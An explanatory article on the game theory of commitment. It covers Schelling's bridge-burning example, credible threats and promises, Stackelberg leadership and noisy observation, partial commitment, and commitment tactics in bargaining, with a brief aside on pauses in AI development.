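# The strategic value of giving up one's own options in bargaining, deterrence and AI restraint

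## What it means to gain by giving up an option

In game theory and the study of bargaining and conflict, a commitment is a step that a party takes now to change what others expect it to do later. The party removes one of its own options, meaning an action it could still take later, or makes that option less attractive to itself. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1950s why such a step can benefit the party that takes it, and economists and strategists have since applied his explanation to wage disputes, price wars, nuclear deterrence and arms control. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and states may want to hold one another to a pause in training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met.

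### The bridge example

Suppose army A holds ground with a river at its back and a single bridge over the river. Army B wants the ground and must decide whether to attack. If B stays out, A gets 10 and B gets 0. If B attacks, A can retreat over the bridge, which gives A 0 and B 10, or fight, which gives each army −5. Both armies know these payoffs.

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last decision. If B attacks, A gets 0 by retreating and −5 by fighting, so A retreats. B can predict this, and so expects 10 from attacking and 0 from staying out. B therefore attacks, and A ends with 0.

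If A burns the bridge in view of B before B decides, A must fight any attack. Attacking is now worth −5 to B and staying out is worth 0, so B stays out and A ends with 10. A has gained 10 by destroying its option to retreat, which it would have used if B had attacked with the bridge still standing.

A's net gain of 10 combines a loss of 5 with a gain of 15. If B attacked anyway, burning the bridge would leave A with −5 instead of 0. Because B decides not to attack, A gets 10 instead of −5. The net gain therefore comes entirely from B's change of decision. If A burns the bridge at night and B never learns of it, B still attacks and A is worse off than if it had kept the bridge.

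### The rule that the example contradicts

By a familiar rule, an extra option never leaves a lone, well-informed decision-maker worse off. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes from Pomona College, explains that nobody has to take the extra option, so it benefits people who want it without harming those who do not. Other Pomona course notes describe standard microeconomics as committed to this claim.

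The mathematics is short. Write u(a, b) for what a person gets from doing a when the rest of the world does b, and let S be the set of actions open to that person. Add one more action, x. For any fixed b, the highest value of u over the larger set is at least as high as the highest value over S, because everything in S is still available. A farmer who can sow wheat or barley loses nothing when a merchant offers rye seed as well. The rain will fall as it would have fallen anyway. (The rule does assume that ignoring the rye costs nothing, and that the farmer will want in spring what the farmer wants now.)

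The rule compares two sets of options "for any fixed b", so it applies only when everyone else behaves the same way under both. The farmer's case meets this condition because rain does not depend on what is in the barn. In the bridge example, b changes with S because B sees what A can do before choosing. B attacks if A can retreat and stays out otherwise, so the rule does not apply.

A can't protect itself by keeping the bridge and resolving to ignore it. Once B has attacked, sticking to that resolution would leave A 5 worse off than using the bridge, and B knows this. An unused option is harmless only if others believe it will stay unused. Everyone in the example is rational, and the rule still holds at the last step, because after an attack A is better off having a bridge. B attacks when there is a bridge because it expects A to use it.

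A party can gain from losing an option even when someone else takes it away. The secret ballot, one of Schelling's examples, prevents voters from proving how they voted. This makes them hardly worth threatening, since any punishment would bear no relation to their actual votes. They also lose the chance to sell their votes, which some may regret.

### Schelling's statement of the result

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, reached this result through a puzzle about haggling. When a buyer will pay more than the least a seller will accept, any price between those limits is better for both than no sale. Each would give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows this of the other, so the logic of the situation doesn't determine a single price. To explain how people still reach agreement, Schelling looked to tactics, particularly voluntary and irreversible sacrifices of one's own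 freedom of choice. He wrote that these tactics rest on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples was burning one's bridges.

The essay became a chapter of his best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960). There he put the point in its most general form: a player can benefit when some or even all of their possible outcomes get worse and none gets better. He thought people found this idea hard to accept.

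In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page recollection from 1993, Schelling wrote that the idea of gaining by giving up an option came to him in graduate school. He was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but had not read the book itself. Before he could develop the idea, he joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. He spent five years in aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington, where he continually saw it at work. He began to write it up after moving to Yale in 1953, and only later realised that it applied to nuclear strategy.

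Commanders burned bridges long before Schelling explained why it could work. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) argues that game theorists had not explained it earlier because of the models they were using. Most work in the 1950s recorded only what each group of players could secure by acting together. This was mathematically convenient, but it left out the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. Without those, there is no difference between burning a bridge before an attack and burning it afterwards. Myerson, himself a game theorist, credits Schelling's book with a decisive influence on the models that came later. He first wrote the piece for a conference in Schelling's honour, so some generosity is to be expected, but he also cites John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who helped build those later models. They wrote in their 1988 book that Schelling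 was the first to point out how much depends on being able, or unable, to make firm commitments.

Schelling cautioned in the 1956 essay that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident. His many examples show that the logic is plausible, but they do not measure how often the tactic works.

### Commitment, threat, promise and credibility

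In the narrow sense that Schelling gave it, a commitment fixes what one will do, come what may. A threat fixes how one will respond. More exactly, to threaten is to assert that one will do, if the other side acts in a certain way, something that one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is merely giving a warning, in Schelling's vocabulary, because he would want to call them anyway. To threaten to shoot the trespasser is another matter. (In wider use, which is more convenient for most purposes, commitment covers any step that binds its maker, including the steps that stand behind threats and promises.)

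By these definitions, "we will fight if you attack" is a threat, because A would rather retreat. B has good reason to disregard it while the bridge stands. A threat or promise is credible if, when the time comes, its maker will have reason to carry it out or no choice but to do so. A's threat becomes credible once the bridge is gone, because A can no longer retreat.

A can get the same result with the bridge intact. If A publicly and irrevocably commits to a penalty of 6 for retreating, then retreating is worth −6 and fighting −5, so A would fight, and B stays out. A penalty of 4 would not work, because A would still prefer retreating, at −4, to fighting. Schelling treated threats, promises and commitments alike as ways for players to visibly and irreversibly reduce some of their own payoffs. Burning bridges in the strict sense means destroying the option, while tying hands means keeping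 it but attaching a penalty for using it.

Credibility is different from toughness or having less to lose. In their 1957 textbook, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa characterised threats by the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me", which Schelling thought was a mistake. The bridge example supports his view. Suppose A would lose 50 in a battle instead of 5, while B's payoffs stayed the same. Once the bridge is gone, B still compares −5 with 0 and stays out. A's potential loss doesn't affect B's choice, because A no longer has a decision to make.

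A promise is a commitment to the other party, needed whenever an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. Schelling introduced the idea with the legal privileges of corporations, which textbooks say include both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that couldn't be would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other party couldn't enforce the agreement. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but both may search desperately for a way to make the oath binding and find none.

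Threats often fail because they are not paired with a promise. Schelling shows this with a small game in which one player, Column, moves first and the other, Row, replies.

| Column's choice | Row's reply | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | i | 2 | 5 |
| I | ii | 1 | 1 |
| II | i | 4 | 4 |
| II | ii | 5 | 0 |

Without commitments, Column chooses I, Row's best reply is i, and Row gets 2. Row would like Column to choose II, so it threatens to answer I with ii, which would cut Column to 1. The threat alone fails because Column can see that Row would also prefer to answer II with ii, leaving Column with 0. Row must also promise to answer II with i, accepting 4 instead of 5. Column then compares 1 with 4 and chooses II, and each of them gets 4. To double its own payoff, Row had to give up its preferred reply to each of Column's choices. Deterrence has the same structure, because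 the threat to destroy an enemy who attacks is of little use if the enemy expects destruction anyway.

### Binding oneself against oneself

People also give up options because they do not trust their own later judgement. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and knew that he would steer for the rocks when he did, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In 1956, the year of Schelling's essay, the economist Robert Strotz published a formal model of a person whose preferences change over time. Such a person can foresee abandoning a plan that looks best today, and so may want to restrict their later choices.

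The two ideas look alike but work differently. In the bridge example, A's preferences never change, and A gains only because B acts differently. The rope in the Sirens example has no effect on what the Sirens do. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the device would still work if nobody else knew about it. A dieter who keeps no cake in the house benefits even if nobody knows, but burning a bridge in secret only loses A an option. Evidence from one field therefore doesn't carry over to the other, and a trial showing that people save more in accounts they can't easily draw on provides almost no evidence about deterrence. Schelling knew the two ideas were connected. In 1960 he borrowed Luce and Raiffa's example of a dieter who accepts a wager not to break the diet, and he later worked on self-management directly.

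Gerald Dworkin argued more generally that more choice need not be better in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (Midwest Studies in Philosophy, *Social and Political Philosophy*, 1982). For example, once doctors can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome before birth and the law permits abortion, having a child with such a condition becomes, more than before, something the parents chose. Others may then hold them responsible for what used to be chance, and press them to choose "responsibly". The rule fails here for much the same reason as at the bridge, even without bargaining or threats. Other people respond to the fact that the option exists, so the parents can lose by having it even if they would never use it.

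Giving up an option still has drawbacks. Some philosophers hold that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a claim that *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) calls standard among liberals. On that view, A loses something by burning the bridge even if doing so leads to a better outcome. The tactic can also fail. B may misjudge the situation, or have orders to attack whatever A does, and then A gets −5 when it could have had 0. With the numbers above, burning the bridge is worthwhile only if the chance that B attacks anyway is below two in three.

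The difficulty is greater for AI. A developer that announces a pause but keeps its staff and computers ready can resume whenever it likes, and its rivals can work that out as easily as B worked out A's retreat. This is a reason to close the option to resume. But one reason to want a pause is that people who decide later will know more. If today's decision-makers settle the matter for them, they give up option value, the expected gain from being able to decide later with more information. If restraint on AI requires closing options, it may conflict with the case for keeping them open.

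## When removing a move changes what the other side does

Giving up an option helps only if the other side sees that it is gone, works out its best reply again and acts on it. Any of these steps can fail. Economists usually study them with two firms that choose how much to produce. A firm can give up some outputs and keep others, and it can commit to too much or too little. The bridge is too simple to show how the steps can fail, because an army can only burn it or leave it standing.

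### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 120 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm makes x units, the other earns y(120 − x − y) by making y units. Its earnings are highest at y = 60 − x/2, which is its best reply to x, so it wants to make half a unit less for every extra unit the first firm makes.

If the firms choose at the same time, the only pair of outputs that are best replies to each other (a Nash equilibrium) is 40 and 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

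Now suppose one firm, the leader, publicly commits to an output x before the other, the follower, chooses. The leader knows that the follower will make 60 − x/2, so its own profit is x(60 − x/2), which is highest at x = 60. The follower makes 30, the price is 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published this argument in 1934, and economists still call such games Stackelberg games.

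As in the bridge example, the gain of 200 has two parts. If the leader made 60 units and the follower still made 40, the leader would earn 1,200, which is 400 less than before. But the follower cuts its output from 40 to 30, which raises the price by 10 on each of the leader's 60 units and adds 600. The table compares this outcome with several ways the plan can go wrong.

| What happens | Leader makes | Follower makes | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
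|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Leader commits, follower adapts | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Leader commits, follower does not adapt | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Follower adapts, leader then cuts back | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| Both commit to 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the follower sees

A follower that never learns of the commitment will go on making 40, so the leader loses by committing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the advantage of moving first also disappears if the follower's observation is even slightly noisy. Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's output that is nearly always right, but any report could be an error. If the follower is certain that the leader has made 60, it will treat a report of 45 as an error and still make 30. But a leader that expects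 the follower to make 30 regardless of the report would rather make 45, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. The same argument rules out every output except 40, which the leader has no reason to change.

Two years later, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on considering only pure-strategy equilibria, in which no player randomises. If players may randomise, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the noise is small.

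A small game shows how randomising makes the commitment effective again. Huck and Müller designed it for an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), with payoffs in German marks. The leader chooses a large or a moderate output, and the follower either cuts its own output or keeps it high.

| Leader's output | Follower's reply | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
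| Large | Cuts back | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| Large | Holds | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | Cuts back | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| Moderate | Holds | 3.20 | 4.80 |

If the follower observes the leader's output perfectly, the leader chooses the large output and gets 4.80. If the follower can't observe it at all, the leader gets 3.20, because the moderate output earns it more whatever the follower does, and the follower knows this. If the follower gets a report that is wrong one time in a hundred, the leader chooses the large output 99 times in 100 in the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. A report of a moderate output is then as likely to be false as true, so the follower can't dismiss it. The follower keeps its own output high after about half of such reports, just enough to make the leader indifferent between its two choices. The leader averages about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation,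 and still averages 4.60 when one report in ten is wrong.

Bagwell's equilibrium also exists in this game, so the disagreement is over which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that leads to theirs. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small noise can destroy particular outcomes in games with more players. But at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives unless the payoffs coincide in special ways.

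Huck and Müller tested the game on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin, in three groups of 20 leaders and 20 followers. In one group, followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, they saw only a report of it, which was right 99 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. The leader drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report. Everyone played five rounds, against a different opponent each time, and learned the result of each round. Huck and Müller later ran a fourth session with 22 people, ten rounds and 90 per cent accuracy.

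| Accuracy of the report | Leaders choosing the large output, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

If Bagwell's equilibrium described experienced players, the last column would be close to zero in the three noisy sessions. It describes beginners fairly well when the noise is obvious, since most leaders facing 90 per cent accuracy started with the moderate output. They switched because followers trusted the reports. In the noisy sessions, followers who read that the output was large kept their own output up in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 per cent), compared with 10.4 per cent among followers who saw the large output directly. Huck and Müller attribute the lack of any upward trend under perfect observation mainly to boredom with such a simple game.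 The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

The experiment is good evidence that people do not reason their way out of believing a mostly reliable report. It is weaker evidence for the exact equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens proposed, because testing it depends on how followers reply to a report of a moderate output, and few followers received one. The errors in the reports were also drawn from an urn, so no leader in Berlin could forge a report. A general or a chief executive often can, and people who suspect forgery may be harder to convince. Huck and Müller thought that play might settle between the two predictions if players had more outputs to choose from.

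Observation can also fail when the follower has to pay for it. *The Fragility of Commitment* applies reasoning like Bagwell's to a follower that must pay a small amount to see what the leader has done. A follower that is already sure what the leader did won't pay to look, and a leader that knows this goes back to the choice it would make if nobody could see it. The paper concludes that payoffs in many standard games are then the same as if the leader's action were invisible, though commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. Randomising makes a difference here too. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. In both models, commitment is at risk when the observer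 is so confident that it stops checking. A party that wants others to believe its commitment therefore has a reason to keep the cost of checking low, even for those who already trust it.

### What the leader can take back

Once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader's best output is 45, which earns it 2,025 instead of 1,800. A follower that expects the leader to cut back to 45 will make 37.5 units instead of 30. The leader would then prefer 41.25, and so on until both firms are back at 40. Announcing an output of 60 therefore achieves nothing if the leader can still revise it when the follower chooses.

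The leader can commit to making 60 by attaching a penalty to any other output. If the two firms fix their final outputs at the same moment, the penalty must be above 400 for the commitment to work whatever the follower expects. When the follower believes the commitment and makes 30, the leader would gain 225 by cutting back, so a penalty above 225 is enough to prevent that. When the follower doubts the commitment and makes 40, the leader would earn 1,200 by keeping to 60 and 1,600 by also making 40, so only a penalty above 400 would keep it at 60. A penalty between 225 and 400 therefore leaves both outcomes possible, and the follower's expectation determines which one occurs.

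The leader also does not have to give up every output but one. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies games in which two players first discard some of their options, each keeping an unbroken range, and then choose from what remains. Its examples include a general who burns a bridge, a firm that sets its capacity, and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a stated percentage. The paper proves that if the commitments lead to an outcome that was not already an equilibrium, at least one player chooses an option at the edge of the range it kept.

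In the duopoly, if the leader discards every output below 60, it will make exactly 60, because it would rather make less and can't. If it discards everything above 60 instead, it will make 40, as it would have done anyway. The options worth removing are those the leader would be tempted to use later. But it can remove too many. A floor of 50 units earns the leader 1,750, while any floor above 80 earns it less than it would get with no commitment. A floor of 90, for example, earns it only 1,350.

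Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, worked out all the payoffs that players can reach when they can first commit to a subset of their strategies and then play the remaining game. He also showed that such commitments can produce efficient outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas repeated a fixed number of times. Bade and colleagues found, however, that when both players restrict themselves this way, the result is generally still inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for both. Committing step by step does not widen the set of outcomes they can reach. The published version, *Bilateral commitment* (2009), adds that in some games these commitments lead to outcomes better than every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

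In all of these models a player may choose to give up nothing. A player that must instead choose from a fixed menu of partial commitments can end up worse off than if it had never been able to commit. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier prove this in *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2024, first circulated in 2022) and illustrate it with two firms whose unit costs fall as they grow. If both firms choose their outputs at once, each makes 5/11, or about 0.45. Before that choice, one firm, the leader, must publicly limit itself either to outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3 or to all outputs outside that range.

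The wider range is risky for the leader, even though it contains 0.45. If the leader picks it and the follower expects the leader to make only 1/8, the follower makes about 0.73 instead of its usual 0.45. The leader would then like to make about 0.23, but that falls in the forbidden band. Of the outputs the leader has kept, 1/8 earns it the most, so the follower's expectation is correct. To avoid that outcome, the leader takes the narrow range, makes 1/3, and earns about a third less than in simultaneous play.

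This outcome is possible but not certain, because the same example has another equilibrium in which the leader earns its ordinary profit. The leader also avoids the trap if it can decline to commit, or if the menu divides its outputs into consecutive ranges without gaps or overlaps. The trap requires firms that react sharply to each other, and in the market with price 120 − Q, no menu can push the leader's profit below 1,600.

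Bizzotto and colleagues also link partial commitment to partial observation. Suppose the leader has fixed its exact output but the follower learns only the range it falls in. Under a natural restriction on the follower's beliefs, the possible outcomes are the same as if the leader had committed only to that range. For example, if an observer can confirm that a plant is large but not how large, its owner gains no more by fixing an exact output than by promising a large one.

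### Whether the reply is the one the leader wants

A follower can see a commitment, believe it and still respond in a way that hurts the leader. If a penalty taker in football irrevocably commits to shooting left and the goalkeeper knows it, the goalkeeper will dive to that side. If diving to the correct side always saves the shot, the taker will not score, whereas a taker who kept the goalkeeper guessing would score about half the time.

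Committing can still be harmless in such a game if the taker commits to a probability. A taker who commits to following a coin toss that the keeper can't see scores as often as before. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the general result for two-player games. If the leader can commit to any mixture of its actions, its possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the Nash equilibria of simultaneous play. They are also at least as high as in correlated equilibria, where both players act on signals from a common source, as drivers do at traffic lights. With three or more players, most of these conclusions no longer hold.

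*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives a simple reason why the leader, the player who commits first, need not do worse than in simultaneous play. The leader can commit to the strategy it would have played in its favourite Nash equilibrium, which may be a random mix of actions, and the follower's strategy in that equilibrium is still a best reply. This assumes that a follower with two equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers. A leader that can commit only to a single action may do worse than in simultaneous play, as a penalty taker would if the goalkeeper knew which side the shot was going to.

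A leader can also raise its payoff by committing to a random mix of actions. In Huck and Müller's game, the follower cuts back as long as the large output is more likely than not. A leader that commits to the large output just over half the time therefore gets nearly 5.60 on average, against 4.80 for choosing it every time. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), when a single action is the best of all possible commitments in a game with finitely many actions, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, the leader could gain by occasionally playing an action that does better against that reply, because a follower that strictly prefers its reply will keep it if the leader does this rarely enough.

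Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that randomising is useful only when the follower can observe the odds but not the result of the draw. A tax office meets this condition if it publishes its audit rate and keeps its list of audits secret, but an army deciding whether to burn its only bridge does not, because the enemy can see whether the bridge is still standing.

Whether the follower also gains depends on how it reacts. Suppose the two firms set prices instead of quantities, and each firm's sales equal 40 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at once, each charges 40 and earns 1,600. If one commits to a price first, it charges 60, the other replies with 50, and the leader earns 1,800, the same as when the firms chose quantities. But the follower now earns 2,500, because the leader's high price lets it raise its own price and still take some of the leader's customers.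 *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that in a broad class of symmetric duopolies, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in simultaneous play.

A follower hurt by the leader's commitment may refuse to adapt, even if refusing costs it money. In the quantity game, a follower that stays at 40 loses 100 and makes the leader lose 600, so the leader should commit only if the chance of such a refusal is below one in three. In Huck and Müller's experiment, 2 of the 20 followers who could see the leader's choice directly refused from the second round on, keeping their own output high when the leader's was large. They received 0.80 marks instead of 2.40, and the leader received 1.60 instead of 4.80. One of them did so in every remaining round. Two is a small number, and the players had only a few marks at stake and never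 met the same opponent again.

### Who commits first

The leader in the duopoly earns its extra 200 only because the follower has not yet chosen its output. If the follower has already built a plant that must make 40 units, the leader's best output is also 40, and committing to 60 would lower its profit by 400. If both firms commit to 60 at the same time, the price falls to zero.

Which firm leads may therefore depend on how much each risks by committing first. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) models two firms that can each fix their quantity early or wait. Committing early is riskier for the firm with higher costs, and by a standard criterion for comparing such risks, only the firm with lower costs commits. This argument predicts who leads when one firm's costs are visibly lower, but it is little help when their costs are about equal.

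A commitment can also backfire if the other side has already committed to a response to it. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with Britain's letters of last resort, in which each new prime minister secretly tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In the paper's imagined variant, an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation, so an order that would normally deter an attack causes one.

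Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if the player making it can't revoke it and can make it conditional on others' commitments. They ask which games keep the same equilibrium payoffs when players can make such commitments, whatever the order. In one of their examples the payoffs change, because a player who commits in advance to destroying both sides unless the other hands over a coin gets the coin, while an empty threat would have failed.

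If a game's ordinary equilibrium is already everyone's favourite outcome, the game is immune because nobody can gain by committing. In other games, immunity is difficult to predict. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and find that only one is immune. In the other, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit. Landis and Schwartzbach also show that checking for immunity is computationally intractable in general, though feasible for two players who can see each other's moves. They were studying smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that anyone can read. Few treaties, laws or corporate promises are as rigid or as transparent, so these results show what commitment could do at its most powerful.

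### A test for commitments

Huck and Müller credit Schelling's 1960 book with the conditions that a useful commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must reliably learn of it. The duopoly and its variants add conditions about timing and the reply. Together, these conditions give four questions to ask about any step that removes an option or makes it less attractive.

1. Does the other side see it? It must learn of the step from evidence that it will act on, and checking must be cheap enough that it keeps looking.
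2. Is it hard to undo? Going back must cost the party more than it would gain, including when the other side doubts the commitment and acts on that doubt.
3. Does it come before the other side moves? The other side must still be free to choose, and must not have bound itself already to a response.
4. Does the party want the reply? The other side's best answer to the step must leave the party better off than if it had kept its options, with an allowance for the chance that the other side refuses to give way.

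## Binding oneself to a demand in bargaining

When two people haggle over a house, both want a sale and each wants the other to give way on the price. If one of them can no longer give way and the other knows it, the one who is bound gets the better price. But both may bind themselves to incompatible demands, and then there is no sale.

### The bargaining range

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $15,000. Both prefer any price between these two to no sale, and those prices make up the bargaining range. Changing the price within the range only shifts money between them. If the buyer calls $16,000 his final offer, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house.

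If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could make his claim true by moving the business, so that the house would be worth only $16,000 to him. The seller would believe him, but the buyer would have gained nothing. Schelling suggested instead an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,500 would then cost him $21,500 in all, so he would refuse. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000, and the seller must take that price or keep the house.

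The forfeit has to be more than $4,000, the buyer's gain at his chosen price. If it were $3,000, he would still pay up to $17,000 rather than lose the house, and the seller could hold out for that price. The buyer also benefits from leaving the seller some profit, since a seller with little to lose may refuse out of spite.

Wealth and strength do not decide such a contest, and Schelling thought they often hurt. A government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse a more capable one. Slantchev's lecture notes on international relations, *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005), define bargaining power as the ability to change an opponent's expectations in one's own favour. By that definition, the United States could have a larger economy than Japan and still struggle for years to open the Japanese market to American cars.

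### Ways to become unable to concede

Few people can make an enforceable bet on the price of their own house. Schelling's more realistic devices also rely on other people. One of the simplest is to send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. If a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. American trade negotiators are in the same position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not reconvene before the talks end. Without such a law, foreign governments may expect them to give way rather than leave without an agreement.

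An agent may also have different incentives from the person it acts for. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy (2001) that supports the general idea. Players who sent a delegate to bargain for them did better when the other side could see the delegate's incentives, both when the players were making the offer and when they were answering it.

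Negotiators who publicly pledge to win a demand put their standing at risk if they settle for less. Before wage talks, union officials may persuade their members that the firm can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without losing their posts or their hold on the members, so they can't prevent a strike if the firm offers no more than that. Leaders who threaten other states in public rely on a similar effect. The pledge works only if the audience learns both the demand and the final terms. An opponent with no audience of its own may therefore insist on secret talks, and both sides may agree to secrecy if they fear a deadlock.

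Precedent helps a party that has other negotiations. A union that deals with many plants can argue that a concession at one would spread to the rest, an argument unavailable to a firm with a single plant. A principle can also make a demand more credible. A threat to strike over the difference between $2.02¼ and $2.07½ is hard to believe, but it is easier to believe if the higher figure follows from a rule that wages keep up with the cost of living, because accepting less would mean giving up the rule.

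Opponents can try to undo all of these devices. The seller of the house can offer the person who holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. That person gets nothing if there is no sale, so almost any sum is worth taking. The buyer can protect himself by betting with many people, which makes it hard to bring them all into the talks, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

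Pledges and precedents can be reinterpreted. If wage talks turn to fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate, the union can settle for less without visibly backing down. Having this way out weakens its original demand. Schelling noted that an opponent should sometimes supply such an excuse, because a party that is ready to concede may wait until it can do so without looking beaten.

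### When both sides can commit

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. When two people bargain there face to face, the first to bind himself to a price wins. When they bargain by letter, each is bound as soon as he signs, but the other does not learn of it until the letter arrives, so both may commit to incompatible prices and lose the sale. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no letter can arrive in time to stop him from committing himself.

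In a small game that illustrates the problem, two negotiators must divide 100. Each can stay flexible or commit to taking 80, and they choose at the same time. The table gives one negotiator's payoff.

| | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 20 |
| Commit | 80 | 0 |

If one negotiator is sure to commit, the other does best to stay flexible and take 20. The game therefore has two equilibria in which bargaining doesn't break down, one favouring each side. Nothing in the game determines which will occur, and two strangers in identical positions have no way to choose between them.

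There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Let p be the probability that the other side commits. Staying flexible yields 50(1 − p) + 20p on average, and committing yields 80(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.6. If each side commits with that probability, both commit, and the talks fail, 36 per cent of the time. Each side's expected payoff is 32, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

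Giving up the ability to commit does not solve the problem if only one side does it, because the other side will then commit every time and leave its rival with 20.

The loss also depends on how much a commitment can secure. If each side can commit to demanding D instead of 80, it does so with probability (D − 50)/50 and expects to receive D(100 − D)/50.

| Committed demand | Chance that each side commits | Talks fail | Each side expects |
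|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Custom can prevent the collision by settling who gives way. In Myerson's teaching notes on Schelling, islanders meet in pairs and each can claim a prize or defer. A lone claimant gets 9, two claimants lose 1 each, and anyone who defers gets 0. Without a custom, each claims nine times in ten and gains nothing on average. If everyone recognises one of the pair as the owner, the other defers and the owner gets 9. But in the division of 100, a custom that always favours one side leaves the other with 20 instead of 32, so that side has good reason to resist it.

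### Commitments that can fail or be revoked

Commitments always hold in the game above, but in Vincent Crawford's (1982) model, negotiators state their demands and then, if the demands clash, decide whether to back down. Neither side knows its penalty for backing down when it makes its demand, and each later learns only its own. Suppose both have demanded 80, and each has an even chance of finding that its penalty exceeds the 20 it would gain by backing down. A quarter of the time, both penalties exceed the gain and the talks fail. They may fail more often than that, because a side with a smaller penalty may wait to see whether the other will back down.

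Abhinay Muthoo (1996) assumed that both sides know in advance the penalty each would face for backing down from its demand, and that the penalty grows with the size of the concession. Each side can then work out how far the other will retreat, and neither gains by demanding more than that. Chlaß and Miettinen summarise this line of work as finding that the talks do not break down and that commitment usually affects only how the gains are divided. The side that faces the larger penalty for each unit it concedes gets the larger share.

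Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) found that breakdown can be hard to avoid when an attempt to commit may fail. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and one tries to commit to taking all of it. If the attempt succeeds, the other side gets nothing whether or not it has also committed, so its own choice matters only if the attempt fails. In that case, a commitment to take everything is worth more than an even split. Both sides therefore try to commit to the whole amount. If each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, both succeed and bargaining breaks down 81 per cent of the time, and each side gets less than 10 on average.

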